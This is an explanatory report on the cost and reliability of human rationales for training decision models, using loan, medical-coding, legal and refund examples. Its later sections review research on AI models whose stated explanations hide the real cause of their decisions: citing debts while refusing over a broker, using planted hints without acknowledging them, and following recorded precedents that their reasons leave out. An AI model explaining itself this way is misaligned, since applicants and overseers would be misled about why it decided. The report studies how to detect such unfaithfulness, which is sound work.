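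Ten graduate students wrote the explanations for the married-couples task, and specialists wrote those for the protein task. For the chemicals task, someone translated existing computer rules into English, so those explanations were not reasons for individual decisions. The comparison also leaves out some preparatory work. The researchers collected 500 explanations from crowd workers to decide which phrases the program should understand, and tuned both methods on 773 to 2,796 labelled examples per task.

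*Teach Me How to Label* (2021) cites similar rates from other projects. In a vision experiment, one explanation was worth 13 to 30 labelled examples, and a text model needed 3 to 20 times fewer labels when it had explanations.

A lender could use this method if it had many undecided files and few decided ones. Its officers would have to state the threshold in their reasons, as in "debts above 43% of income".

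### New notes, old letters and model drafts

An agency can ask officers to write reasons for training, reuse the reasons already in its decision letters, or have a model draft reasons for staff to check. The table gives the estimated cost of each option for 1,000 loan files. The estimates count 4 minutes for the officer to read and decide a file and 3 minutes to write a reason, and they assume that extracting a reason from a letter and removing names takes 1 minute.

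| Source | Extra time per file | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Officer writes the reason while deciding | 3 minutes | 50 hours |
| Officer rereads an old file and writes the reason | 7 minutes | 117 hours |
| Staff extract the reason from an existing letter | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Model drafts the reason and an officer rereads the file to check it | 4 minutes | 67 hours |

Using existing letters avoids the expense of writing new ones, but they may cover only some of the decisions. A lender that explains only its refusals has no written reasons for its approvals. If it gives the model a note whenever one exists, the presence of the note will reveal the decision, and the model may learn nothing from its contents. Separating the reasons from template text may also take longer than the minute assumed here.

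Rationales drafted by a model cost almost nothing to produce, and the preference experiments of Just and colleagues suggest that they can be good value. Adding them reduced the number of preferences needed by up to two-thirds, so each preference with an explanation replaced at most three without one. But no one checked the drafts in that experiment, and human checking is the expensive part.

McDonnell and colleagues asked a second group of workers to review an earlier worker's judgment and excerpt. Reviewing took 26 seconds, about as long as judging the page from scratch, but the reviewers also had to write a comment, which probably slowed them down. They corrected 82% of the wrong judgments and introduced no new errors.

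In the loan officer example, checking a draft takes 4 minutes if the officer has to reread the file, one minute more than writing a reason during the original decision. Checking takes less time while the officer still has the file open. But a busy officer may accept any draft that sounds right, including one that gives a different reason from their own.

### Model-made highlights in medical coding

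Hospitals turn each patient's discharge summary into standard diagnosis codes, which they use for billing. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) paid two people with medical degrees £10 per summary to highlight the passages that support each code. One of them highlighted all 150 summaries, and the other checked some of the codes in 13. The first person's work cost about £1,500, or 28 pence for each of the 5,391 highlights. The study doesn't report how long the work took, so we can't calculate an hourly rate.

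A language model, Gemini 2-Flash, highlighted another 122,000 summaries. Paying people to do this at £10 per summary would have cost more than £1.2 million. To improve the model's choices, the researchers tried adding human highlights to its instructions, taken from five summaries for each of five common codes. Annotating these summaries, at most 25 in total, cost no more than £250, and the examples raised the model's overlap with human highlights by about half on average. For high blood pressure, the F1 score for matching words rose from 27 to 54 out of 100.

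Training on model-made highlights did not improve coding accuracy. A model trained on codes alone had an F1 of 73.4, and one trained on codes and highlights had 73.3, though the second model's explanations matched human highlights slightly better. Another design produced explanations that matched much better, but it coded less accurately, with macro F1 falling from 61.1 to 53.5. Both designs used highlights that Gemini made without human examples. When Li and colleagues trained models on the improved highlights, they measured only how well the explanations matched human ones, so the effect on coding accuracy is unknown.

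In this case, an explained summary improved accuracy no more than a plain one, so even very cheap highlights would not be worth buying for accuracy alone. A hospital might still buy them to help its staff check the codes.

### Costs that timing studies miss

Pay does not affect the break-even rate if the same person decides and explains. It does if, for example, junior staff can label files but only a specialist on twice their pay can explain the decisions. The specialist's 3 minutes then cost as much as 6 minutes of a junior's time, which raises the rate from 1.75 to 2.5. The specialist would also have to read the file, which would raise the rate further.

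Guidelines and training take a fixed amount of time, however many files there are. If they take 100 hours, they add 6 minutes per file over 1,000 files and raise the break-even rate to 3.25. Over 10,000 files, they add 36 seconds per file and the rate is 1.9. Guidelines can also take several attempts. McDonnell and colleagues began with detailed instructions, but workers found them frustrating, and every new batch of pages produced more exceptions. Short instructions worked better, but workers with no guidance on length gave excerpts too short to be useful.

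Collecting reliable reasons costs an agency more because annotators disagree about which words to highlight. In the medical coding study, the two annotators' highlights had a word-level F1 of only 53 out of 100, largely because one marked more than the other. The second annotator marked about 80% of the words the first had marked, while the first marked only 44% of the second's. The annotators of film reviews also differed in how much they marked, averaging from 5 to 11 highlights per review, and in a few cases two of them marked the same words as evidence for opposite labels. Having a second officer read and explain every loan file would double the time to 14 minutes per file, for a break-even rate of 3.5. Doing this for only a sample would take less time and might be enough to find unclear instructions.

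Collecting reasons can also expose mistakes in the labels. The medical annotators found no supporting passage for about 7% of the codes, and the researchers think most of these were errors by the original coders. An agency would have to pay someone to investigate such cases, but its archive would end up with fewer errors.

Written reasons need their own check for personal data, because an officer may mention a name, an illness or a family dispute that the structured file omits. Highlights are easier to handle, since a program can store their positions and apply them to a redacted copy. Even after names are removed, an agency may not be free to use any model it likes. The hospital records in the coding study had been stripped of identifying details, but their licence prohibited sending them to services such as ChatGPT. The researchers could use Gemini because it did not train on their data.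 They also ran an open model, LLaMA-3.3, on their own computers, and its highlights were nearly as good.

Rationales can become obsolete when the rules change. An earlier collection of medical highlights used hospital records coded under ICD-9, which ICD-10 has since replaced. Its annotators recoded the records in ICD-10, and a program converted their codes back to ICD-9. On average, only 37% of the codes for each record matched the originals, so Li and colleagues built a new collection.

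However, reasons can reduce the work needed for some updates. If the lender raises its debt limit from 43% to 50%, the refusal of the applicant at 48% is no longer a good example. Plain labels don't show which refusals depended on the old limit, so someone would have to review them all. With the officers' notes, the lender can search for refusals based on debt and review only those.

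## Whether people's stated reasons are their real ones

A loan officer's note can misstate why the officer refused an application. For example, the officer might write "debt payments too high for income" when the real reason was that the application came through a broker. A note can also give a reason that the law or the lender's own rules don't allow, as when an officer honestly writes "came through a broker" but the lender doesn't accept that as a ground for refusal. Or the note can be incomplete, for example because it omits that the officer would have approved the loan with a guarantor.

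These faults can occur separately. The false note about debts still states the lender's rule correctly. It could therefore mislead an applicant, who has a legal right to the true reasons, without misleading a model about when to refuse an application.

### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, chose the best and explained why. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

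In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered simple questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the share of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

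Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by consulting their general beliefs about what causes such choices and reporting whatever seems plausible. Their reports will therefore be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, such as a debt ratio of 48% against a limit of 43%. The broker is a much less plausible reason for a refusal, so an officer whom the broker influenced may sincerely blame the debts. Notes would then be least reliable about spurious cues, which are a large part of the reason for collecting notes.

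The studies were small, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They reported that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. Critics objected that the researchers never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's related study found clear evidence that people had some access to the causes of their judgments.

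People in the stockings study may also have given a true but incomplete reason. If they examined the pairs from left to right and the last one felt softest, "it felt softest" accurately describes the final step in their choice, even though the order produced the feeling. An officer who writes "the file looked risky" could likewise be right about the final step if the broker's name made the file look risky.

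Those studies compare groups, so they can't usually show that a particular person's explanation is false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

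Participants immediately noticed that the experimenter had swapped the photographs in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including the swaps they reported later, they detected at most 26%. In most of the other trials they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the photograph in their hand had. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. A reviewer who reads only a decision-maker's written reasons would presumably be no better at spotting false ones.

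Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the explanation that participants had noticed the swaps and kept quiet. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reported similar results with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

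Participants in the experiments chose between jams, where little was at stake, or between faces, where there was no rule to apply. A loan officer applying a 43% limit would probably notice if someone presented their refusal as an approval, at least on the same day. The experiments are more relevant to officers who explain old files, because those officers start from the recorded outcome, much as the participants started from the photograph in their hand. If a clerk had mistakenly entered "deny" for an approved loan, an officer might well find a reason for the denial. Having officers write down their reasons when they make the decision reduces this risk.

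### Bail, traffic and parole

Judges and magistrates work under rules, so their decisions resemble lending decisions more than a choice of stockings does. English magistrates deciding whether to release a defendant before trial are legally expected to weigh factors such as the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's record. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two models of these decisions in two London courts. One weighed and combined the relevant information, as due process requires. The other was a simple rule that predicted a restrictive decision if the prosecution had requested one, or if the police or an earlier bench had already made one.

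The simple rule predicted the decisions better in both courts. Dhami called this "passing the buck". It might be harmless if the police and prosecution had already weighed the facts properly, but their own decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If the rule describes how the magistrates decided, a written reason such as "likely to abscond" would often misstate why they made the decision. A model trained on the full case facts and those reasons would then be fitted to a relationship that is barely present in the magistrates' decisions.

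However, a rule can predict decisions even if nobody used it to make them, and Dhami's finding hasn't held everywhere. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) compared the same kinds of model on 639 traffic court files and did not reproduce it, although the simple rule fitted nearly as well as the weighing model while using only a fraction of the information. When two such different models fit almost equally well, the decisions alone are weak evidence of which one the judges followed.

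*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour started each session at about 65%, fell to nearly zero and returned to about 65% after a food break. If the breaks caused this pattern, the judges' written reasons left out an important part of the explanation, since no judge would cite an approaching break as a reason for ruling against a prisoner.

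But the boards did not hear cases in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016, Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, about seven minutes compared with five for the others. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be refusals, even if hunger and tiredness have no effect. His simulations suggest that the original study overestimated the effect of breaks, perhaps by a lot.

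The parole study is therefore weak evidence that judges' stated reasons are false. It is better evidence that spurious cues easily get into an archive of rulings. A model given each case's position in the session could predict the rulings quite well, whatever caused the pattern.

### Reasons written for the institution

Even if deciders know exactly why they decided as they did, their written decisions may give different reasons because someone else writes them. In a United States disability case, for example, if the judge gives the decision writer instructions with little detail, the draft will contain the reasons the writer would have given.

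Stated reasons can also come from a template. For years, many disability decisions used a standard paragraph that rejected claimants' accounts of their symptoms to the extent they conflicted with the judge's finding about what the claimant could still do. In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), a federal appeals court objected that this reversed the proper order, because a judge should assess the claimant's account before deciding what the claimant can do. Judges who used the paragraph may have reasoned in the proper order, but a model trained on thousands of copies would learn the reversed one, and the repetition would make the mistake look like a consensus.

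Decision-makers also write with an appeal in mind. Appeal courts usually defer more to a judge's findings of fact than to interpretations of law, so a judge with two grounds for a decision has a motive to emphasise the factual one. A loan officer who worries about both a high debt ratio and some odd bank statements will likewise tend to cite the ratio, because a ratio of 48% against a limit of 43% is hard to dispute. The note then gives a true and valid reason but omits the bank statements. If training penalises the model for relying on anything outside the notes, the model could approve the next applicant with odd statements and low debts.

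### The case for using the reasons anyway

Having to give reasons can change the decision. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), Liu gave judges in China an invented case and found that those who had to write reasons were less influenced by legally irrelevant information about the people involved than those who only had to decide. The workers who judged web pages more accurately when they had to supply an excerpt may have benefited in a similar way. If so, the evidence of confabulation about stockings and faces is a poor guide to officers who know from the start that they must justify a refusal, because the requirement may have stopped them from relying on the broker.

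Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of research on accountability that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves to a decision tend to defend it. Loan officers usually know what their manager thinks of broker applications, so requiring them to write notes for the manager might make their decisions more uniform without making them better.

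A reason that played no part in a decision can still be the right one to teach a model. The lender wants a model that applies its rules, and an accurate simulation of the officer would include the officer's prejudices. Suppose the officer refused the applicant with debts at 48% of income, and the real reason was the broker, but the officer wrote "debts above 43% of income". The false note is better training data because it matches the lender's rule, and an honest note would teach the model to discriminate against broker clients. Nisbett and Wilson's theory gives this argument some support. If people explain their choices by consulting general beliefs about what counts as a good reason, an officer's notes should be a decent record of what the officer thinks the rules are.

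This seems to be the strongest argument for training on notes whose honesty nobody can verify, but it holds only if the stated reason justifies the outcome. Suppose the officer refuses a broker client whose debts are 30% of income and writes "short time in current job", although the lender has no rule about time in a job. The label is then wrong as well, and the note makes it look justified. A model trained on the pair may learn to refuse people with new jobs, and to give that reason for refusals that have another cause.

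A lender can sometimes detect that a stated reason for refusing loans isn't the full one by checking files where the same reason did not lead to a refusal. Say 400 past applicants had been in their jobs for less than a year, half of them direct applicants and half broker clients, with similar incomes and debts. The lender approved 180 of the direct applicants but only 40 of the broker clients, and the notes on the 160 refused broker clients all cite the short time in the job. That can't be the whole explanation, because 90% of the direct applicants were approved despite it. The comparison doesn't prove that using a broker affected the decisions, since the two groups may differ in some way the files don't record, but it shows which notes to investigate before training on them.

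Each fault needs its own check:

| Fault in the note | Likely effect on the model's decisions | How a lender could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| False about the decider | Small if the stated reason justifies the outcome, otherwise a bad rule with a good excuse | Compare files that share the stated reason but have different outcomes |
| Wrong in law | The model learns a forbidden or outdated ground | Ask a policy specialist to read the notes |
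| Incomplete | The model fills the gap with whatever else predicts the outcome | Ask a second officer to decide from the note alone |

### One lawyer's reasons read by another

The last of these checks resembles an experiment in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026). The experiment used ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One legal expert read only the facts of each case, without the court's conclusion, and highlighted the passages that supported a violation. A second expert then saw only the highlights and judged whether, taken together, they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

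The second expert found the first expert's highlights supportive in eight of the ten cases. That is encouraging for human rationales, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The first expert also knew which article to look for and which conclusion the argument had to support, which made the task easier than deciding the case. The experiment tests whether one lawyer can follow another's selection of the evidence. It can't show whether the highlights match the court's real reasons, because the first expert was not one of the judges.

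Two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, did much worse. The researchers had trained a model to predict violations, and they used these methods to extract the passages that mattered most to its predictions. The second expert found MaRC's passages supportive in three cases and ISR's in one, and found them neither supportive nor sufficient in the others. The human highlights succeeded in five cases where MaRC's passages failed, and the reverse never happened.

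MaRC nevertheless had the best scores on the usual automatic tests. Its sufficiency for the model, rescaled against an empty input, was 0.61, compared with 0.25 for randomly chosen text. The passages were therefore fairly good evidence for the model but mostly useless to a lawyer. The model may have relied on things that aren't legal grounds, or the methods may have cut the text into fragments a person couldn't read, such as "stated that, based". The human expert mostly chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages and kept the order of events, which is especially important in fair-trial cases. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, but under either one, the extracted passages don't look like a good substitute for human rationales in training.

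Namazov and colleagues put the cost of their small expert study at thousands of euros, so they tried three small language models as replacements for the second expert. None scored above 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sometimes a model rated the same highlights as sufficient to establish a violation but not supportive of one.

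## Whether the trained model's explanations match its decisions

A model trained on loan officers' files learns to imitate both the decision and the note explaining it, and it can learn them from different parts of the file. Suppose a lender's officers refuse most clients who come through a broker, then look for an acceptable reason to write down. If the client's debts exceed 35% of income, they write "debt payments too high for income", and otherwise "short time in current job". In these files, the broker field best predicts the decision and the debt figures best predict the note, so a model that learns both well will refuse clients because of the broker and choose its explanation from their debts, much as the officers did.

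Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because a joint loss never compares the decision with the note. If the model gave the true reason for its refusal, "came through a broker", the loss would penalize it because no officer wrote that.

The problem can also occur when the officers' notes are honest. In the ambiguous archive, a model can base its refusals on the broker even if the officers refused people for their debts and said so. The model then copies notes that were faithful to the officers' decisions but are unfaithful to its own.

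Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, accept that a large model could learn to answer and explain well without using the same information for each. They looked for signs of this in T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, after training it on human explanations for e-SNLI and for common-sense questions. When they added random noise to the input, the answers and explanations broke down at about the same level of noise. They also deleted the words that had mattered most to the model's answers from the texts and retrained it, which damaged the explanations more than deleting random words did. Deleting the words that mattered most to the explanations likewise damaged the answers.

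So this model did not fully separate the two tasks. But noise corrupts the whole text, so two unconnected programs might also fail together. The deletion test is better evidence, though in these datasets the words that support an answer are usually the ones a person would mention in explaining it. In the loan file, by contrast, the broker and the debts are separate fields. Wiegreffe and colleagues call their tests a necessary check that can't establish faithfulness.

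### Changing the facts in the loan file

A lender can test an explanation by changing the fact it names and running the model again. Suppose the model refuses the applicant, whose debt payments are 48% of income, with the note "debt payments too high for income". The lender lowers the monthly debt payments from $1,250 to $1,050, which is 40% of income and within the limit, and changes nothing else. If the model still refuses, and approves only when the lender changes the application channel from broker to direct, the stated reason did not decide the case.

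Running all four combinations of the two fields separates more possibilities. Each column of the table shows a model that relies on something different:

| Debt payments and channel | Debts only | Broker only | Either is enough | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250, broker | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $1,050, broker | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| $1,250, direct | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
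| $1,050, direct | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The note is faithful for the model that relies only on debts and unfaithful for the one that relies only on the broker. It is incomplete for the other two. If either ground is enough for refusal, changing one field at a time never changes the decision, and a lender that ran only those tests would wrongly conclude that neither field matters. If the model needs both grounds, it approves the loan when the debts are lowered, so the note appears to pass the test, even though someone with the original debts who applied directly would also have got the loan.

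The model may also have learned a limit of 38% instead of 43%, in which case the debts would still explain its refusal at 40%. Testing payments of $520, or 20% of income, would help to rule that out. The lender must also update anything that depends on the payments, such as a stored debt ratio or a sentence in the applicant's letter. Otherwise the model may refuse because the file contradicts itself. A result from one applicant is weak evidence about the model, so the lender should repeat the test on a sample of refusals.

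Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, ran a related test on T5 models trained on human explanations, so their results are more relevant to a lender's model than most. They inserted a few words that changed a model's answer and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, the model answered that a description of a man in a black suit doesn't settle whether the phrase "a tall person in a suit" is true. When the researchers changed the phrase to "a tall person in a blue suit", the model answered that the two contradict each other, but its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of the color.

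The researchers found at least one such failure for 31% to 37% of the e-SNLI test cases and for 43% to 59% of the cases in two common-sense tasks. They tried up to 32 insertions per case and needed only one to succeed, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are false. When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation left it out about half the time on e-SNLI and 74% to 88% of the time on the other tasks. In one design, a model wrote the explanation first and a second model decided from the explanation and the input. This design was no more faithful than designs that decided first.

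They also rebuilt inputs from the model's stated reasons alone and checked whether it gave the same answer. On one of the common-sense tasks, it gave a different answer in 23% to 40% of cases. On e-SNLI the figure was only 8% to 10%, but the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs.

Most newer tests use prompted models, which are general-purpose models that receive instructions but no training on the task or on anyone's rationales. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, gave eight of them 100 invented client profiles with 18 fields each. The models chose one of 13 financial advisers for each client and named the three fields that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then scored every field f in two ways:

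necessity(f) = share of runs in which changing only f changes the choice

sufficiency(f) = share of runs in which keeping f and masking the other 17 fields preserves the choice

The models' rankings agreed only weakly with either score. The average correlation was about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. In about 58% of responses, a field the model hadn't named scored higher than one it had. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because each score came from at most three runs, so one of the 15 unnamed fields could score higher by chance. In a second task, rating how risky a prompt was, the rates were only 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. But each of those prompts contained three or four risks, so there was usually at most one that the model hadn't named.

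Necessity and sufficiency are both worth measuring. For the loan model that refuses on either ground, the debts and the broker each have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so a lender that measured only necessity would miss both. The choice of measure also affects what goes into an adverse action notice, since the official examples allow different ways of selecting the principal reasons, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

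More capable models do better on some of these tests. When Pawar and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 from none to high, the share of adviser explanations that omitted a more sufficient field fell from 76% to 40%. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would change. Larger models succeeded more often (the correlation between size and success was 0.87).

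*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a less strict test and reaches a more favourable conclusion. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and finds that models' explanations do help. The result of such a test depends on which related inputs the researchers choose. The explanation "debt payments too high for income" will predict the broker-based model's decisions very well when the applicants with high debts are also the ones who used the broker, but it will fail on the broker's clients with low debts.

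### Removing or editing the reasons, and planting hints

If a model reasons in writing before it decides, researchers can also intervene on the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each step is necessary to the answer. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions.

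A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. If a lender deletes the step "1,250 is 48% of 2,600", both numbers are still in the file. The model can redo the division and refuse the loan for the reason the lender deleted.

Another test alters the model's reasoning and checks whether the decision changes to match. *RFEval* (2026) gives the model contrary reasoning, then checks whether its position changes and whether its whole output is consistent. In the loan example, the lender could replace the model's reasoning with "debts are 38% of income, which is within the limit". If the model still refuses the loan without comment, its reasoning probably doesn't control its decision. If it first corrects the figure to 48%, the refusal is consistent with its reasoning.

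A model can pass a test that edits its explanation and checks whether the decision changes, even if the explanation omits the real reason. Suppose the model writes "debt payments too high" whenever an application comes through a broker, then bases its decision on that sentence. Editing the sentence will change the decision, but the model wrote it because the application came through a broker.

Researchers can test for that kind of hidden influence by planting a hint. They add a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert chose B. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt could influence models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025 and found that they also often used hints without disclosing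 them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that explanations are often unfaithful.

Results since then vary widely by model. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints influenced 10,276 answers from 12 reasoning models, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method of judging acknowledgement raised the rate for GPT-OSS-120B from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered that for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%, so a ten-point gap between two models may not reflect a real difference.

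A lender could take only limited reassurance from even the best of these scores. A planted hint is unusual and easy to mention, whereas the broker is an ordinary field in every application, and the officers' notes used to train the model include thousands of refusals that don't mention it. Hint tests also cover only the cues that researchers think to plant. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out a more general problem: the process behind a model's prediction is usually unknown, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior.

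### True reasons that leave the applicant denied

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested whether changing the facts an explanation names would reverse a denial. Programs made the decisions under fixed rules, so Arunkumar could compute every reason for each denial exactly. Four of the seven rule systems controlled access to computer systems, and the others covered food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. Twenty prompted models received the requests and decisions, usually with the rules, and wrote 141,750 explanations.

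In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the program would still refuse it because of the home. The loan model that refuses on either ground shows the same pattern, but in the housing case both grounds are valid.

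An explanation can lead to approval only if the facts it names include at least one from every independent reason for the denial. If Δ is the set of facts the explanation names and the applicant could change, the condition is

Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that names only the assets fails. Naming any one reason in full would be enough if all the reasons shared a fact, but in six of the seven systems, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the denials with several reasons. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how often real applicants have more than one reason for denial.

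For denials with several reasons, the five most advanced models named facts that, if changed, could reverse the decision 92% to 99% of the time. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the advanced models averaged 84%. The measure is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it names would reverse the decision, even a change it doesn't suggest. When Arunkumar asked three small models what the person should change and then made exactly those changes, the program approved 17% to 21% of the requests.

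Language models acting as judges mostly missed the problem when asked whether the reasons were correct. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of a sample of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that could reverse the denial from those that couldn't, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, since the family's assets do exceed the limit. But an explanation whose reasons are all correct can still be of little use to the family if it leaves others out.

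When asked whether changing the named facts would lead to approval, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. An agency that uses a model to check its letters therefore has to ask the model whether following a letter would lead to approval, and has to test the model on cases where the agency already knows the answer.

Asking the models to list every rule that caused the denial also helped, raising the success rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 points. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference. The models were explaining a program's decisions, not their own. None had trained on human rationales for the task, so the study doesn't show what such training would do.

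### Past cases that pull in two directions

Some systems show a model a few similar past cases each time it decides, instead of training it on past cases. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the influence of the facts in those cases from the influence of the recorded decisions. In one example, a customer wants a refund from Steam, an online games shop, because an update removed a game's co-operative mode. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days of purchase if the game has been played for under two hours, and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion.

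Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three similar cases recorded as denials, and it refused the refund in all six tries. When they changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the refund in all six. In one of its stated reasons, the model cited both the similar cases and the rule on discretionary refunds.

The main experiment used 65 such requests under nine policies. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved them, depending on what the three past cases contained. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1% of them.

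| Decision recorded in the past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect when no decisions were shown, with an approval rate 26 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points. The facts may have this effect because a customer who played for three hours looks worse beside customers who played for less than two.

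If the facts only helped the model notice real weaknesses in a request, they should mainly reduce approvals of requests that deserve refusal. Three people used the written policies to judge 40 of the requests. Approvals fell by about 25 points for requests they would approve and 23 points for those they would refuse, so the facts weren't just correcting wrong approvals. With so few requests, though, the true drops for the two groups could differ quite a lot.

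The requests were all close calls for DeepSeek, and the past cases were near-copies of them. When the past cases were instead near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, while the effect of the facts fell only from 29 to 22.

If a refund decision depends on the recorded decisions, an explanation that cites only the policy is unfaithful. Yao and colleagues measured the decisions but not how often the stated reasons mentioned this influence. Like Arunkumar, they used prompted models. An agency could measure how often the influence is disclosed by switching the recorded decisions and checking whether the stated reason accounts for any resulting change in the refund decision.

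### Filtering and checking reasons

An agency can remove suspect notes before training, for example those whose stated reason didn't lead to a refusal in similar files. This keeps the model from learning some bad excuses. At 4 minutes a file, rereading 10,000 files would take about 667 hours, so most agencies would check only a sample or the notes that an automatic comparison picks out. In the misinformation experiment described earlier, a smaller, checked set of rationales led to better decisions than a larger, unchecked one, but better decisions don't guarantee faithful explanations. Filtering also can't help with the ambiguous archive, where every note is honest.

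A model that checks recorded decisions can make mistakes too. Yao and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases, then had a model make a new decision on each retrieved case before showing it. On their planned measure, this reduced the effect of the wrong records by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their goal of 70%. The reductions could have been due to chance. Part of the remaining effect came from the checking model's mistakes.

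When a system produces an explanation, it can also check that explanation by changing or removing the cited evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applied such checks to alerts about possible money laundering. Of the changes that the system predicted would reverse its decision, 41% did so without the checks and 58% did with them. The system's score for updating its reasons when evidence was removed rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The checks require extra runs of the model for every case.

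### Deciding from the rationale alone

If one model writes the reasons and a second model decides from those reasons alone, the decision has to depend on them. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost this way. The two common-sense rows use different versions of the same dataset, with three and five answer choices.

| Task | Input and human reasons | Human reasons only | Model-written reasons only |
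|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 98.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| Common sense, three choices | 90.4% | 84.8% | 53.5% |
| Common sense, five choices | 80.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |

The loss is small on e-SNLI, where people were told to write self-contained explanations, but severe on the common-sense questions. An officer's note that omits the 43% limit would probably cause a similar problem. The arrangement also requires two models.

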